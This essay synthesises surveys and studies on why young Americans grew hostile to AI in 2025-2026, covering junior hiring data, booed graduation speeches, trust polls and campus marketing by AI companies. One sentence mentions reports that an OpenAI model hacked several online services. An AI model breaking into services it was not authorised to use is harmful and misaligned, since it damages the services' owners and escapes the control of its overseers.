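US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, so higher borrowing costs could have slowed hiring at around the same time. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, challenged the Stanford study. According to The Economist, they found that advertised vacancies in exposed occupations had fallen as sharply for senior workers as for junior ones, and had begun to fall before ChatGPT. Google has an interest in the question because it sells AI, but that doesn't invalidate the evidence on timing.

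If firms stop recruiting at every level, the number of young employees falls fastest, because experienced people already have jobs and beginners do not. A general hiring freeze could therefore produce much of the age pattern without any firm choosing AI over a junior employee. The effect may be larger in jobs exposed to AI, since many require a degree and people enter them later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that a similar gap appears in occupations that do not usually require a degree, where workers start earlier.

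They also tested directly whether interest rates explained the gap between the occupations most and least exposed to AI. Occupations sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to be less exposed, and the gap was about 18 points after controlling for that sensitivity. It also kept widening after rates peaked and began to fall. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss the effect of high borrowing costs on software and consulting.

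Over-hiring explains part of the decline. Young people's employment in exposed jobs held up unusually well during the pandemic, and by mid-2020 it was 13 points higher, relative to the least exposed jobs, than in 2018 and 2019. This relative level has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of the fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The end of the hiring boom cannot explain the other 17 or so, which took the relative level below where it was in 2018 and 2019.

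Studies disagree about whether remote work explains the link between AI exposure and weak junior hiring. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler, who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that the link largely faded once they accounted for working from home. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis on payroll data, the AI link grew stronger and the remote-work link shrank. The result depends on the data, and nobody has yet shown which source is more reliable for this purpose.

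Education makes the largest difference. When the Stanford economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap fell from 18 points to nine. Pandemic schooling may have left recent graduates less prepared, in which case nine points is the better estimate of AI's effect. But AI may instead be replacing the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, and adjusting for education would then remove part of that effect.

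Another reason for caution is that young workers in exposed industries suffered similar losses before generative AI existed. Meng and Chen used government records to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44, in exposed industries and in others. Employment of the young in exposed industries has recently fallen about 16% relative to what trends in the other three groups would predict. It fell about 15% by the same measure after the 2001 recession and 18% after that of 2008–09. Young people in these industries evidently suffer whenever hiring slows. Older workers in the same industries also lost jobs in the earlier slumps but do not appear to have done so this time, which may be new.

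### Graduates in 2026

Recent graduates face a worse job market than graduates usually do. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put their unemployment rate at 5.7% in the last quarter of 2025, up from 5.3% the previous quarter. It was still about 5.7% in the first quarter of 2026, when Quartz (2026) reported that 41.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that do not require a bachelor's degree. The overall unemployment rate was 4.2%, though graduates normally do better than the average worker, according to Entrepreneur's *How Today’s Tough Job Market Could Haunt Recent Graduates for Years*. It quotes the Harvard economist Lawrence Katz saying that the market feels like a recession for young graduates, though there is no recession overall.

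Two studies from September 2026 disagree about AI's part in this. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) examines June, July and August, when many new graduates enter the job market and their unemployment rate is nearly two percentage points higher than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 did not rise sharply compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young workers without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking for one raised the rate by almost two points without changing the conclusion.

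Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, asked instead which graduates were struggling. They scored each college major's exposure to AI by the jobs its graduates took before generative AI spread, so a student's own reaction to AI could not affect the score. They found that among new graduates in the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by five percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because these graduates moved into lower-paying sectors.

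Both results can be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a shop counts as employed, so the loss appears in earnings records but not in the unemployment rate. Averages over all graduates also mix majors exposed to AI with less exposed ones such as nursing and teaching. An effect on a minority of graduates would be hard to detect in a monthly survey that interviews few of them.

The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank that focuses on workers' interests, argues in *Class of 2026* (2026) that AI does not explain young people's weak job market. Unemployment has risen over three years among young people both with and without degrees, and 85% of young graduates work in occupations where employment has grown strongly. In a companion article, EPI blames a low rate of hiring across the economy. This is a persuasive explanation of the general weakness, which AI probably did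 not start, but it does not explain why, within a weak market, young people have done worst in the jobs where people hand the most work to AI.

Employers have very likely reduced their hiring of young people for office jobs exposed to AI by more than a general slowdown would explain. AI is probably one of the causes, but the size of its contribution is unknown. Estimates that account for education or for conditions in each firm are mostly between about 5 and 12%, well below the headline 19%, and even these may include the effects of other causes.

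### Which fears the data support

A student who hopes to become a junior programmer or analyst has good reason to expect a harder job search than students had four years ago. But the data don't support the belief that AI is already destroying jobs throughout the economy. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. About 9% credited AI with a promotion or other advancement. Most young adults expect fewer jobs within 20 years, and employment records up to 2026 cannot refute that forecast, especially while the technology is improving so quickly.

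Weak hiring alone does not explain the hostility either. The employment gap grew gradually, from 15% to 19% in about a year, while the share of Gen Z angry at AI rose by nine points. British firms exposed to AI have also slowed junior hiring, yet young Britons were much less worried than young Americans when Pew surveyed both in 2025. The hostility probably comes from job prospects combined with something else, such as how much people hear AI blamed for them.

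A fall in hiring nevertheless affects far more people than the number of missing jobs suggests. Suppose a firm has 100 junior employees, of whom 30 leave or are promoted each year. It can reduce its junior staff to 90 without dismissing anyone by hiring 20 people that year instead of 30. This cuts its junior staff by 10% but its openings by a third. If 600 people apply, the loss of ten openings lowers the chance of success for all of them, from one in 20 to one in 30. Applicants may respond by applying to 50% more firms. If everyone does so, the firm receives 900 applications for its 20 places, and the chance falls to one in 45.

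Irene Chang graduated in industrial engineering from Georgia Tech in May 2026. She told NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that she had sent about 450 applications and had about 19 interviews but received no offers. She was not dismissed from a job, so she would not appear in any count of jobs lost to AI.

Applicants like her can rarely find out whether an employer turned them down because of AI, interest rates or a stronger candidate. Many will blame AI because they hear about it constantly, and some of them will be right. Their anger may therefore depend on how hard it is to find a first job, whatever the cause, so it could ease if hiring recovers, even as employers use more AI.

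## The booed graduation speeches of 2026 and distrust of AI companies

In May 2026, students at several American universities booed graduation speakers who praised AI. Many of these graduates were about to begin the kind of job search that Irene Chang described. *The sound of graduating from college in the AI summer of 2026* (Hollingsworth and Gecker, 2026), an Associated Press (AP) article, describes four of these ceremonies.

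| Speaker | Position | University | What students booed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gloria Caulfield | Executive at a property developer | Central Florida | Her claim that AI is "the next industrial revolution" |
| Scott Borchetta | Head of the record company Big Machine | Middle Tennessee State | His remark that AI is "rewriting production" in music |
| Eric Schmidt | Former chief executive of Google | Arizona | His forecast that AI will touch every profession and relationship |
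| Chris Duffey | "AI evangelist" at the software company Adobe | Marquette | His message about innovation |

Caulfield spoke on May 8 to graduates in the arts, humanities and communication, some of whom yelled that AI sucks, according to 404 Media's *Students Boo Commencement Speaker After She Calls AI the ‘Next Industrial Revolution’*. Surprised by the boos, she turned to ask the people behind her what had happened. The audience cheered when she said that AI had not been a factor in people's lives a few years earlier, then jeered again when she added that they now had it in the palm of their hand. The boos were clearly about AI, because an audience that was bored or just disliked her would not have cheered in between.

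Borchetta spoke the next day, according to Michigan Public's *Advice for 2026 commencement speakers* (2026). When students booed, he told them to deal with it and make the tool work for them. Schmidt tried a gentler approach a week later, before about 10,000 graduates in Arizona. He said he could hear them and understood their fear of jobs "evaporating", but the boos continued.

Some of the jeering at Schmidt had another cause. Olivia Malone, a 22-year-old graduate, told the AP that people around her were shouting about the Epstein files, documents on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Schmidt's name appears in them, which the AP notes does not imply wrongdoing. At Marquette, students had petitioned for a different speaker before Duffey spoke. Some booed him even though he told them that only they could decide what should be done with innovation. They seem to have objected mainly to the university's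 choice of a man whose job is to promote AI.

Students also booed at Glendale Community College, where the president explained that a new AI system was reading out the graduates' names. The system had skipped some names, and the college later apologised and blamed technical issues. The booing is weak evidence of opinion on AI, since families would probably boo any machine that skipped graduates' names.

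### What the students objected to

Malone complained that her university discouraged students from using AI, penalised them when they did, and then invited a champion of AI to speak to them. She compared the speech to a very long advertisement for Gemini, Google's chatbot. Sami Wargo, who graduated from Marquette at 21 and joined the booing there, had applied for around 30 jobs without success. Many of the job listings asked for people who could "collaborate with AI", but most of her classes had banned it.

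Both women were angry partly at their universities, which had forbidden AI and then celebrated it. AI companies could not have prevented that anger by choosing their words more carefully. Wargo also called AI a growing threat to her class's jobs, a common view among students. The AP cites a 2025 Harvard poll in which about 70% of college students saw AI as a threat to their job prospects, compared with 59% of all adults under 30 in Harvard's poll that fall.

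The AP quoted no student who enjoyed the speeches or disliked the booing, so its report gives no idea how many there were. The noise is not much of a guide either. The sound level of a crowd rises with the logarithm of the number of people making noise. If 1,000 of the 10,000 graduates in Arizona booed, they were quieter than the whole crowd would have been by only

10 × log₁₀(10,000 / 1,000) = 10 decibels

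People typically hear a sound that is 10 decibels lower as about half as loud. Booing from one student in ten would have been about 10 decibels lower than booing from all of them, so a tenth of the students could have made enough noise to fill the stadium.

Boos may also have been less common than the coverage suggests. In a New York Post column, *Scaring college kids about AI coming for their jobs*, Schlott (2026) counted at least 25 graduating classes that had heard a speech about AI, while the AP describes boos at four. Some of the other speakers criticised AI, and the AP may not have mentioned every case of booing. Still, a speech that praises AI to polite applause is unlikely to make the news, and Stewart and Tanner probably overstate the pattern when they write that graduates "routinely" booed speakers who praised AI. The four cases are also not independent, because video of Caulfield's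 speech spread widely and gave later audiences an example to copy, although Borchetta's audience had only a day to see it.

The speeches about AI that audiences reportedly liked attacked it. According to *Ronny Chieng says what everyone’s thinking about AI at Harvard* (General, 2026), students at Harvard's Class Day applauded loudly when the comedian told them that their generation's mission was to "destroy AI". Applause for a comedian is weak evidence that students want to destroy AI. But technology companies recruit heavily at Harvard, so the joke might have failed there if only students with poor prospects disliked AI.

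Rogelberg (2026), in *College students are booing commencement speakers celebrating AI*, points out that students still use AI to cheat in exams. This would be hypocrisy only if the students who booed were also the ones cheating, and nobody has checked whether they were. A student who obeyed a ban on AI while her classmates got better marks by ignoring it would have an extra reason to boo.

### Did the industry teach young people to fear AI?

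Schmidt and Borchetta told graduates that they could shape AI or put it to use. The industry had already given them a much bleaker message. In May 2025, when most of the class of 2026 were finishing their third year, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to 10–20%.

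On one view, the industry has itself to blame for the boos, because its leaders spent a year telling young people that AI would take their first jobs. Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026) asserts that predictions of a job-loss "bloodbath" are clearly affecting the mood, even though research finds that AI eliminates far fewer jobs than people think. Schlott similarly complains that graduation speakers are making Gen Z more anxious about a future nobody can foresee.

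The timing gives this view some support. Young adults became much more likely to expect job losses between the 2025 and 2026 surveys by Gallup and Bentley University. However, Pew had already found concern about AI rising among young adults between August 2024 and June 2025. Amodei gave his warning only weeks before Pew's June 2025 survey, so he can't have caused much of that rise.

Many older workers also believed the forecasts, though Amodei's warning was about entry-level jobs. Gallup found that the share of people aged 45 to 59 who expected job losses rose nine points in the same year, to 84%. Yet in Pew's surveys, people in late middle age became less concerned about AI over roughly the same period, so expecting job losses does not seem to be enough to turn people against it.

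Employers, as well as AI companies, spread the message that AI is taking jobs. Stewart and Tanner note that employers may be blaming AI for layoffs they are making for other reasons, a practice called "AI-washing". For example, a retailer that has had a bad year might prefer to tell investors that it is automating. Its former employees and their friends would then hear that AI took the jobs.

The main defence of the warnings is that young people deserve the truth. An 18-year-old choosing a degree will be looking for work at about 22, so a five-year forecast is more useful to her than to almost anyone else. Amodei defended his warning by saying that those who build the technology have a duty to be honest about what is coming. If he believed his forecast, keeping quiet would have protected the industry's reputation but denied students a chance to plan differently.

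This is a good argument for telling people about a risk, but anyone who makes it must also tell them how uncertain the risk is. The more careful estimates of the loss of young people's jobs in AI-exposed occupations by mid-2026 were mostly between 5 and 12%, and AI may not have caused all of that. Losing half of all entry-level office jobs would be far worse. Amodei's five years run until 2030, so he may yet prove right. But a student who heard only the headline in 2025 could easily have concluded that her degree was already worthless.

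Listeners also have trouble telling such a warning from a sales pitch. When an executive says his product could do the work of half the junior staff, a 21-year-old has reason to worry, but her future employer has reason to buy the product. The executive may be sincere, but he still profits if employers believe him.

According to Stewart and Tanner, technology leaders have since walked back their predictions of mass layoffs and now talk more about AI helping people with their work. Job losses so far have been much smaller than predicted, which could justify the change. But the leaders also had reason to calm a backlash, and young people can't easily tell which reason mattered more. Stewart and Tanner think the new message will achieve little. They consider Gen Z's objections well founded and think that addressing them requires binding rules on matters such as labour and the environment, rather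 than better public relations.

### Do young people trust the companies?

Surveys suggest that the students who booed were louder than other young adults but not very different in their opinions. The Bentley-Gallup surveys ask how far people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. Among adults under 30, trust fell sharply in one year:

| Trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, ages 18–29 | 2025 | 2026 |
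|---|---|---|
| A lot or some | 30% | 20% |
| None at all | 29% | 41% |
| All other answers | 41% | 39% |

Even if Gallup had interviewed only 300 young adults each year, the drop from 30% to 20% would exceed the margin of error, which would be about seven points before weighting. Among adults of all ages, trust fell from 31% to 27%. Since about a fifth of adults are under 30, this implies that trust among older adults fell only from roughly 31% to 29%. Young adults therefore account for about half of the national decline. They used to trust businesses about as much as older adults did, but now trust them considerably less.

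Gallup's question covers every business that uses AI, including a bank that screens loan applications or a shop that answers complaints with a chatbot. A poll that CNBC and Generation Lab published in August 2026 is more specific. It asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, according to TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI*. Most respondents distrusted all nine. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives exact figures for eight of them:

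| Executive | Company | Trust him on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft | 35% |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI | 31% |
| Elon Musk | SpaceX, Tesla | 30% |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta | 29% |
| Sundar Pichai | Google | 26% |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | 24% |
| Peter Thiel | Palantir | 21% |
| Alex Karp | Palantir | 19% |

These percentages probably exaggerate how much young people know about the executives. Where the reports give both trust and distrust, the two add up to about 100%, with no share left for people who had never heard of the person. The 19-year-olds in the sample probably did not all have a considered opinion of Satya Nadella, for example. People who have to answer about a name they don't recognise will probably go by their general feeling about technology bosses, so the poll is better evidence of that feeling than of the ranking. The gaps of a point or two between Altman,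 Musk and Zuckerberg could easily be chance.

Amodei's low score suggests that candour may not earn trust, but it doesn't prove this, because many respondents may not have known who he was or what he had predicted. Karp and Thiel may have come last because their company, Palantir, supplies systems for military targeting and helps the American authorities find people to deport. TechSpot also mentions recent reports that an OpenAI model had hacked several online services, which could have lowered trust in the whole industry that month.

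Young Americans distrust corporate power more generally, so the owners of the largest AI companies would not be popular with them even without AI. In Harvard's fall 2026 poll, 68% saw the power of large corporations as a serious threat to their long-term financial security, and 64% said the same of AI replacing jobs. The question about corporations did not mention AI, so people angry at landlords, insurers or supermarkets would also have agreed. The Harvard Crimson reports that 54% of the same sample wanted an annual tax on household wealth above $50 million, including 42% of young Republicans.

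Older people distrust the companies as well. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, report an October survey of 2,980 adults by the University of Southern California. In that survey, 71% had no trust in big technology companies to act in society's interest when developing data centres, and 59% had no trust in the national government to do so. The question concerned only data centres, which are unpopular in themselves. Among older generations, 79% thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI, slightly more than the 74% of Gen Z and Millennials who thought so. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 48% of people aged 65 and over did not trust AI at all, about double the rate among Millennials.

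Young adults therefore stand out more for how quickly they came to distrust the industry than for how much they distrust it. The boos expressed a common opinion with unusual anger. Nearly half of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, but fewer than a third of Gen Z say it makes them angry.

### The technology or its owners?

Disliking AI companies is different from disliking AI, and the graduation speeches provide evidence of both. Caulfield works in property and Borchetta in music, so the students who booed them were probably reacting to AI itself. Malone complained that Schmidt's speech sounded like an advertisement, which was an objection to who was speaking and what he stood to gain.

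Polls also show that many people use AI products whose makers they distrust. In the Generation Lab poll that Talev reported, 61% of adults aged 18 to 34 had used ChatGPT in the past month. In Generation Lab's other poll, taken at about the same time, 31% of that age group trusted Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT. If both polls are accurate, at least 30% of young adults use ChatGPT but do not trust him (61% + 69% − 100%). In the USC survey, 73% of daily AI users of all ages wanted more regulation of AI and data centres, nearly the same share as among people who never use AI.

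Most young adults want AI companies regulated, but they disagree about who should set the rules. In the CNBC poll, 40% chose the federal government and 36% an independent body of experts, while only 8% wanted no regulation. Some of those who favor regulation may be willing to accept AI if it is better managed, while others may dislike AI and see regulation as the closest they can get to eliminating it.

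An experiment could help to separate distrust of AI companies from hostility to AI itself. Researchers could describe the same chatbot to a group of young people, telling a random half that a large technology company runs it and the other half that a public university does. If the second half were much less hostile, ownership would explain much of the hostility. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because many young people fear that AI will weaken their thinking or devalue art, and a chatbot that writes essays could do both whoever owned it.

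### Does the distrust come from social media?

Stewart and Tanner see the backlash against AI as a continuation of a decade of falling trust in technology companies. Google and Meta were powerful long before they sold chatbots, and Gen Z grew up using their products. The two writers cite a 2023 Brookings analysis, which found that the youngest adults had lost confidence in major technology firms faster than any other age group. It also warned that the public's initial goodwill toward new technologies such as chatbots could fade sooner than it had for earlier ones. In their view, young people were already suspicious when the same companies told them that AI would improve their lives.

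The polls only partly support the idea that social media is the main source of the distrust. Zuckerberg and Musk, who both run social networks, rank in the upper half of executives for trust on AI, when on this explanation they should be at the bottom. Fame may help them, though, since a well-known person can have admirers as well as enemies. Morning Consult also measured adults' net trust in different kinds of company to use AI responsibly, which is the share who trusted them minus the share who distrusted them. AI companies scored −14, large technology companies −18 and social media companies −23. Being new to the public seems to have helped AI companies a little, if these differences are more than noise.

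Disillusion with social media also began too early to explain, by itself, why young adults lost so much trust in businesses' use of AI between 2025 and 2026. It may instead make them quicker to assume the worst about what AI companies do. In late 2025, OpenAI tested suggestions for other companies' apps inside ChatGPT, and many users took them for advertisements. The company switched the feature off within days, then announced in February 2026 that it would test labelled advertisements below the chatbot's answers. People who had seen advertising fill their social media feeds had good reason to expect the same in ChatGPT.

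## Free subscriptions and paid student ambassadors: does marketing on campus work?

While young adults were losing trust in AI companies, the companies were giving students free subscriptions, selling accounts to whole universities and paying undergraduates to recruit their classmates. These campaigns may well win users, but there is little public evidence on whether they improve anyone's opinion of AI.

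### From free exam help to a free year

The big student offers began just before the final exams of spring 2025. OpenAI gave students in the United States and Canada two free months of ChatGPT Plus if they signed up between March 31 and May 31, according to a post on its forum, *ChatGPT Plus is free for college students in the US and CANADA*. The subscription normally cost $20 a month. Engadget's *OpenAI's $20 ChatGPT Plus is now free for college students* quotes the company calling the offer "an experimental consumer program". Elon Musk's xAI matched the offer with its chatbot Grok, and Google gave American students a free year of its paid Gemini plan, according to Brookings' *Generative AI is coming for our students*.

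That August, Google gave a free year to students in Japan, Indonesia, South Korea and Brazil as well. It promised homework help, research reports and a mode called Guided Learning, in which students get questions instead of just the answer. It also pledged $1 billion over three years for AI education, job training and research in the United States.

Google brought back its free year for students in August 2026. American students get the AI Pro plan, and students in more than 140 other markets get the cheaper AI Plus (Shen, 2026, *Start the semester with one year of Gemini, on us*). Canadian students became eligible later (MobileSyrup, 2026, *Post-secondary students in Canada can get Gemini free for one year*). Students have to enter a payment method, and Google charges Americans who do not cancel $19.99 a month after the first year, or about $240 a year. OpenAI gives university students in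 the US and Canada $100 to spend on its coding tool (*Codex credits for Students*). It has also launched ChatGPT for Teens, which Android Authority (2026) describes as an attempt to attract younger users with homework help.

Some sales pitches touch on young people's fears. In fall 2025 the AI search company Perplexity promoted its Comet browser to students with the line "Get your assignments done faster". Most of Gen Z thinks that AI built mainly for speed will make learning harder. Gallup warns that organisations that present AI only as a productivity tool may deepen young people's scepticism, though it has not tested this. A notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school recommended Comet to computer science students on the grounds that many were worried about the job market and the browser would speed up their search. Students who blame AI for that job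 market might resent the recommendation.

OpenAI also courted the graduating class directly. On May 6, 2026, it honoured 26 students and young builders in *Introducing ChatGPT Futures*, which called the class of 2026 the first to start and finish college with ChatGPT. Two days later, graduates in Florida booed a speaker for praising AI.

### What student ambassadors earn

Companies pay student ambassadors to promote their products to fellow students. Anthropic chose its first group at a few universities in April 2025, according to The Pitt News, and one ambassador at the University of Pittsburgh told the paper that the mission was "just to promote the use of Claude". Anthropic also pays students to run clubs, which were active at more than 50 universities by September 2025, according to Marketing Brew's *On campuses, GenAI companies brand themselves as academic friends, not foes*. The sign-up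 form *Join Your University's Claude Builder Club This Spring!* offers members a free Claude account, developer credits, merchandise and prizes.

The work resembles a junior marketing job. Anthropic's *Join a Claude Campus Program* asked ambassadors to host events, approach academic departments and "create content to spread the word about why you love Claude". Google describes the main task as "driving awareness and usage", and its ambassadors report regularly on event attendance and social media engagement. Perplexity had students staff all-day stalls, where they made sure visitors installed its browser, Comet, and set it as their default where possible. OpenAI's "Campus Leads" work in pairs to run four workshops a semester and a weekly session for student projects. Google and OpenAI bar their ambassadors from representing rival AI companies. Microsoft has ambassadors for its assistant,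 Copilot, on more than 100 campuses.

| Scheme | Period | Pay | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fall 2025 | $1,750 | 10 weeks, hours not stated |
| Anthropic | September 2026 to June 2027 | $3,600 | School year, hours not stated |
| Perplexity, referrals | Fall 2025 | Up to $20 per new user | No set hours |
| Perplexity, events | Spring 2026 | $500 per event, plus bonuses | At least 10 hours a week |
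| Google | March to June 2026 | Hourly wage | Up to 10 hours a week |
| Google | August or September to December 2026 | Hourly wage | Up to 15 hours a week |
| OpenAI | August 2026 to June 2027 | Stipend each semester, sum not stated | 4 to 6 hours a week |

Google's advertisement gives a full-time salary range of $46,000 to $61,500, or about $22 to $30 an hour if the hourly wage is based on the same range. Perplexity paid $1,000 for its minimum of two events a month, which took some 43 hours, or about $23 an hour before bonuses. Anthropic's newer stipend, described in *Supporting student builders*, is twice the old one but covers ten months instead of ten weeks, so monthly pay has fallen from about $760 to $360.

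These schemes cost the companies very little. Anthropic hired two students per campus in fall 2025. At 50 universities, their stipends would have totaled $175,000.

### The argument over Cal State

When a university buys accounts for everyone, students get the product whether or not they asked for it. The largest such deal is at California State University (CSU), which has 22 campuses. In February 2025 it announced it would pay OpenAI $17 million for 18 months of ChatGPT Edu, the chatbot's university version. CSU awarded the contract without competitive bidding and has since renewed it for three years at $13 million a year, according to Michigan Public's *This big university system is embracing AI* (2026).

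The contract covers about 470,000 students and, as Local News Matters (2026) reports, 63,000 faculty and staff, so the new rate is about $24 per person a year, or $2 a month. This low price is the best argument for such contracts, because a student who cannot spare $20 a month gets the same tool as one who can. CSU's chancellor, Mildred García, told the Los Angeles Times (2026) that the system could show how to bring in AI "thoughtfully, equitably and responsibly". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, makes a similar case for the free subscriptions. He says regular access to computers in graduate school changed his life, and that students will need AI skills at work.

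The companies can also cite evidence of demand. A Duke University official told Marketing Brew that 20 to 30 students is normally considered a good turnout for a technology workshop there, but four workshops on generative AI in the summer of 2025 drew 700 to 800. Greg Feingold, who runs Anthropic's community programmes, said in the same article that the company's campus events deliberately explore how AI could harm education.

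Critics at CSU object to both the product and the timing. The petition *Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans* argues that ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot that was not designed for teaching and differs from the free version only in privacy and security. More than 1,600 faculty, students and alumni had signed it by March 2026, according to *How Cal State Became Ground Zero for the Fight over AI* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). An article published by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP) notes that the university bought the accounts during a budget crisis in which San Francisco State proposed to lay off 50 to 75 tenured and tenure-track professors.

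Others worry about companies' access to young people in general. Brookings likens the student offers to the early years of social media, when companies reached children before anyone had settled on rules, and wants AI firms to accept a legal duty of care. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to get College Kids Hooked on AI* argues that a student who goes to a chatbot instead of a human tutor loses social contact and may also get a wrong answer. *AI Companies Are Preying on Under-Resourced Schools, Students Say* (Williams, 2026) reports the complaint that poorer schools are spending scarce money on AI while short of staff. Pupils at LaGuardia High School in New York rallied on October 20, 2026 to demand a freeze on AI.

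If the petitioners are right that the paid version hardly differs from the free one, the contract would help poorer students less than its defenders suggest. It would also spread AI less than its opponents fear, because students could already use ChatGPT for free. CSU would then be paying mainly for the privacy protections. The petition doesn't show how common the opposition is, since its 1,600 signatures equal about 0.3% of the people the contract covers.

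### Use, preference and opinion

A campaign can get more students to use a product without making them prefer the brand or think better of AI. For example, Google's free year comes with five terabytes of storage, so a student might sign up just to back up her photographs.

Many surveys measure how much students use AI, but little of this evidence shows what marketing contributed. Fortune (2026) cites a study by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation in which 57% of American college students used AI in their coursework weekly and 20% daily. California State University (CSU) reports that 84% of the students who responded to its fall 2025 survey used ChatGPT. About 80,000 students took part (Campus Technology, *CSU Shares AI Learnings in Systemwide Survey*, 2026) out of more than 470,000 invited (eCampus News, 2026), a response rate of about 17%. Students interested in AI may have been more likely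 to respond. One would have to compare CSU with similar universities that had no contract to tell whether the contract led to any of this use.

Gallup surveyed Gen Z once before and once after the first wave of student offers. Weekly use of AI barely changed between the two surveys, so the giveaways did not greatly change the generation's habits. They could still have influenced the students they were aimed at. If college students make up a quarter of Gen Z, an eight-point increase among them would raise the total by only two points.

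The companies have the best data on brand preference. Perplexity judged its event hosts partly by whether the students they signed up kept using its products. But continued use overstates preference if Comet has become the default browser or a subscription renews automatically. A student who pays Google $19.99 in the thirteenth month may prefer Gemini or may have forgotten to cancel. Perplexity paid up to $20 for each new user, which shows that it expected students to be valuable customers, but not that it was right. It also warned its student promoters against "poor quality referrals", presumably because some people would install the browser once to help a friend collect the money.

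The evidence is weakest on whether campus marketing changes students' opinions of AI. Anthropic publishes warm testimonials from ambassadors, but it selected and paid those students. At CSU, 84% of student respondents used ChatGPT and 82% worried about AI and job security, so at least 66% did both. Majorities also thought AI could boost creativity and innovation. The survey took place after the contract began and had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether free accounts made students more or less worried.

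### Familiarity, pressure and the sense of being sold to

In 1968 the psychologist Robert Zajonc argued that people come to like something more simply by being exposed to it repeatedly. He showed students invented words, Chinese-style characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times, and they rated the ones they had seen more often more favourably. If he was right, a Claude logo on every noticeboard should gradually make students like Claude more. But the effect is most reliable for things people have no opinion about, and later experiments found that when people already dislike something, seeing it repeatedly may not help and can even make them dislike it more. Repeated marketing may therefore help a little-known brand more than it helps AI in general.

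Jack Brehm's 1966 theory of reactance predicts that people who feel a message is limiting their freedom will want to restore it, often by doing or valuing whatever the message discourages. James Pennebaker and Deborah Sanders tested this in the 1970s by hanging anti-graffiti signs in toilets on an American campus. The stern signs attracted more graffiti than the polite ones. An AI company should likewise expect more resentment if a university requires every student to use the company's chatbot than if the university only offers it.

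Marian Friestad and Peter Wright argued in 1994 that people learn over their lives how persuasion works, and reinterpret a message when they notice it is meant to sell them something. A classmate's enthusiasm for an app means less once students learn that she earns $20 per sign-up. In a 2017 experiment with 237 students, Nathaniel Evans and colleagues found that the label "Paid Ad" on an Instagram post helped people recognise it as advertising, and that those who recognised it and remembered the label thought less of the brand. But students may understand why Google gives away a year of Gemini and still consider it a fair trade.

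The three accounts make different predictions about the same campaign:

| Situation | Repeated exposure | Reactance | Recognition of the selling purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A free account that students can ignore | Liking grows slowly | Little effect | Small loss of trust, or none if the deal seems fair |
| A course that requires one company's chatbot | Liking grows slowly | Liking falls even though use rises | Little effect if the teacher gains nothing |
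| A friend who recommends an app and turns out to be paid | Liking grows slowly | Little effect unless the friend is pushy | Liking falls when the payment comes out |

Ambassador schemes seem especially vulnerable to the last problem. For its first group of ambassadors, Google asked for a "strong, authentic network among peers" and a large social media following. *Claude Student Ambassador*, an agency's recruitment page for Anthropic's scheme, sought students who "understand what's trending". Much of their value comes from seeming like ordinary friends. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, tells paid endorsers to disclose the connection. Friestad and Wright's theory implies that disclosure will reduce the goodwill the companies are paying for.

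Some reactions on campus fit these theories, but each has other explanations. KPBS's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* (2026) reports that Katie Karroum, an officer of the Cal State Student Association, was shocked by the ChatGPT Edu announcement because she would have expected the chancellor's office to consult students first. That sounds like reactance, although nobody had to use the accounts and she was objecting to how the university made the decision. Piedmont Exedra's *Cal State struck a deal with OpenAI* reports that some students and faculty refuse to use ChatGPT and that the university left them to work out ethical uses alone. Those who refuse may be resisting pressure or may simply believe that the chatbot is bad for learning. The experiments by Zajonc, Pennebaker and Evans did not involve AI products, so we can only guess how strongly each mechanism operates here.

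### More access at school, less excitement

Two figures appear to show that access to AI makes young people less excited about it. Gallup found that the share of school pupils who could use AI tools on school computers rose from 36% in 2025 to 49% in 2026. Over the same year, excitement about AI among Gen Z fell by 14 points.

The rise in access is too large to be chance. Gallup's 2026 sample included 656 pupils, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. Even if the 2025 margin was as wide, the margin on the change would be 7.6 points. But Gallup asked only pupils about school computers, while the excitement figure covers everyone aged 14 to 29, most of whom have left school.

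At least ten points of the 14-point fall in excitement must have come from something other than the new access. Pupils are probably about a third of the people the survey represents, so a 13-point rise among them means that about 4% of Gen Z gained access. Even if every one of those pupils had been excited about AI and lost that excitement on seeing it at school, the total would have dropped by about four points.

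That limit assumes that few pupils lost access during the year and that those who gained it did not put off anyone else. Neither assumption is certain, but both would have to be badly wrong for school computers to explain most of the fall.

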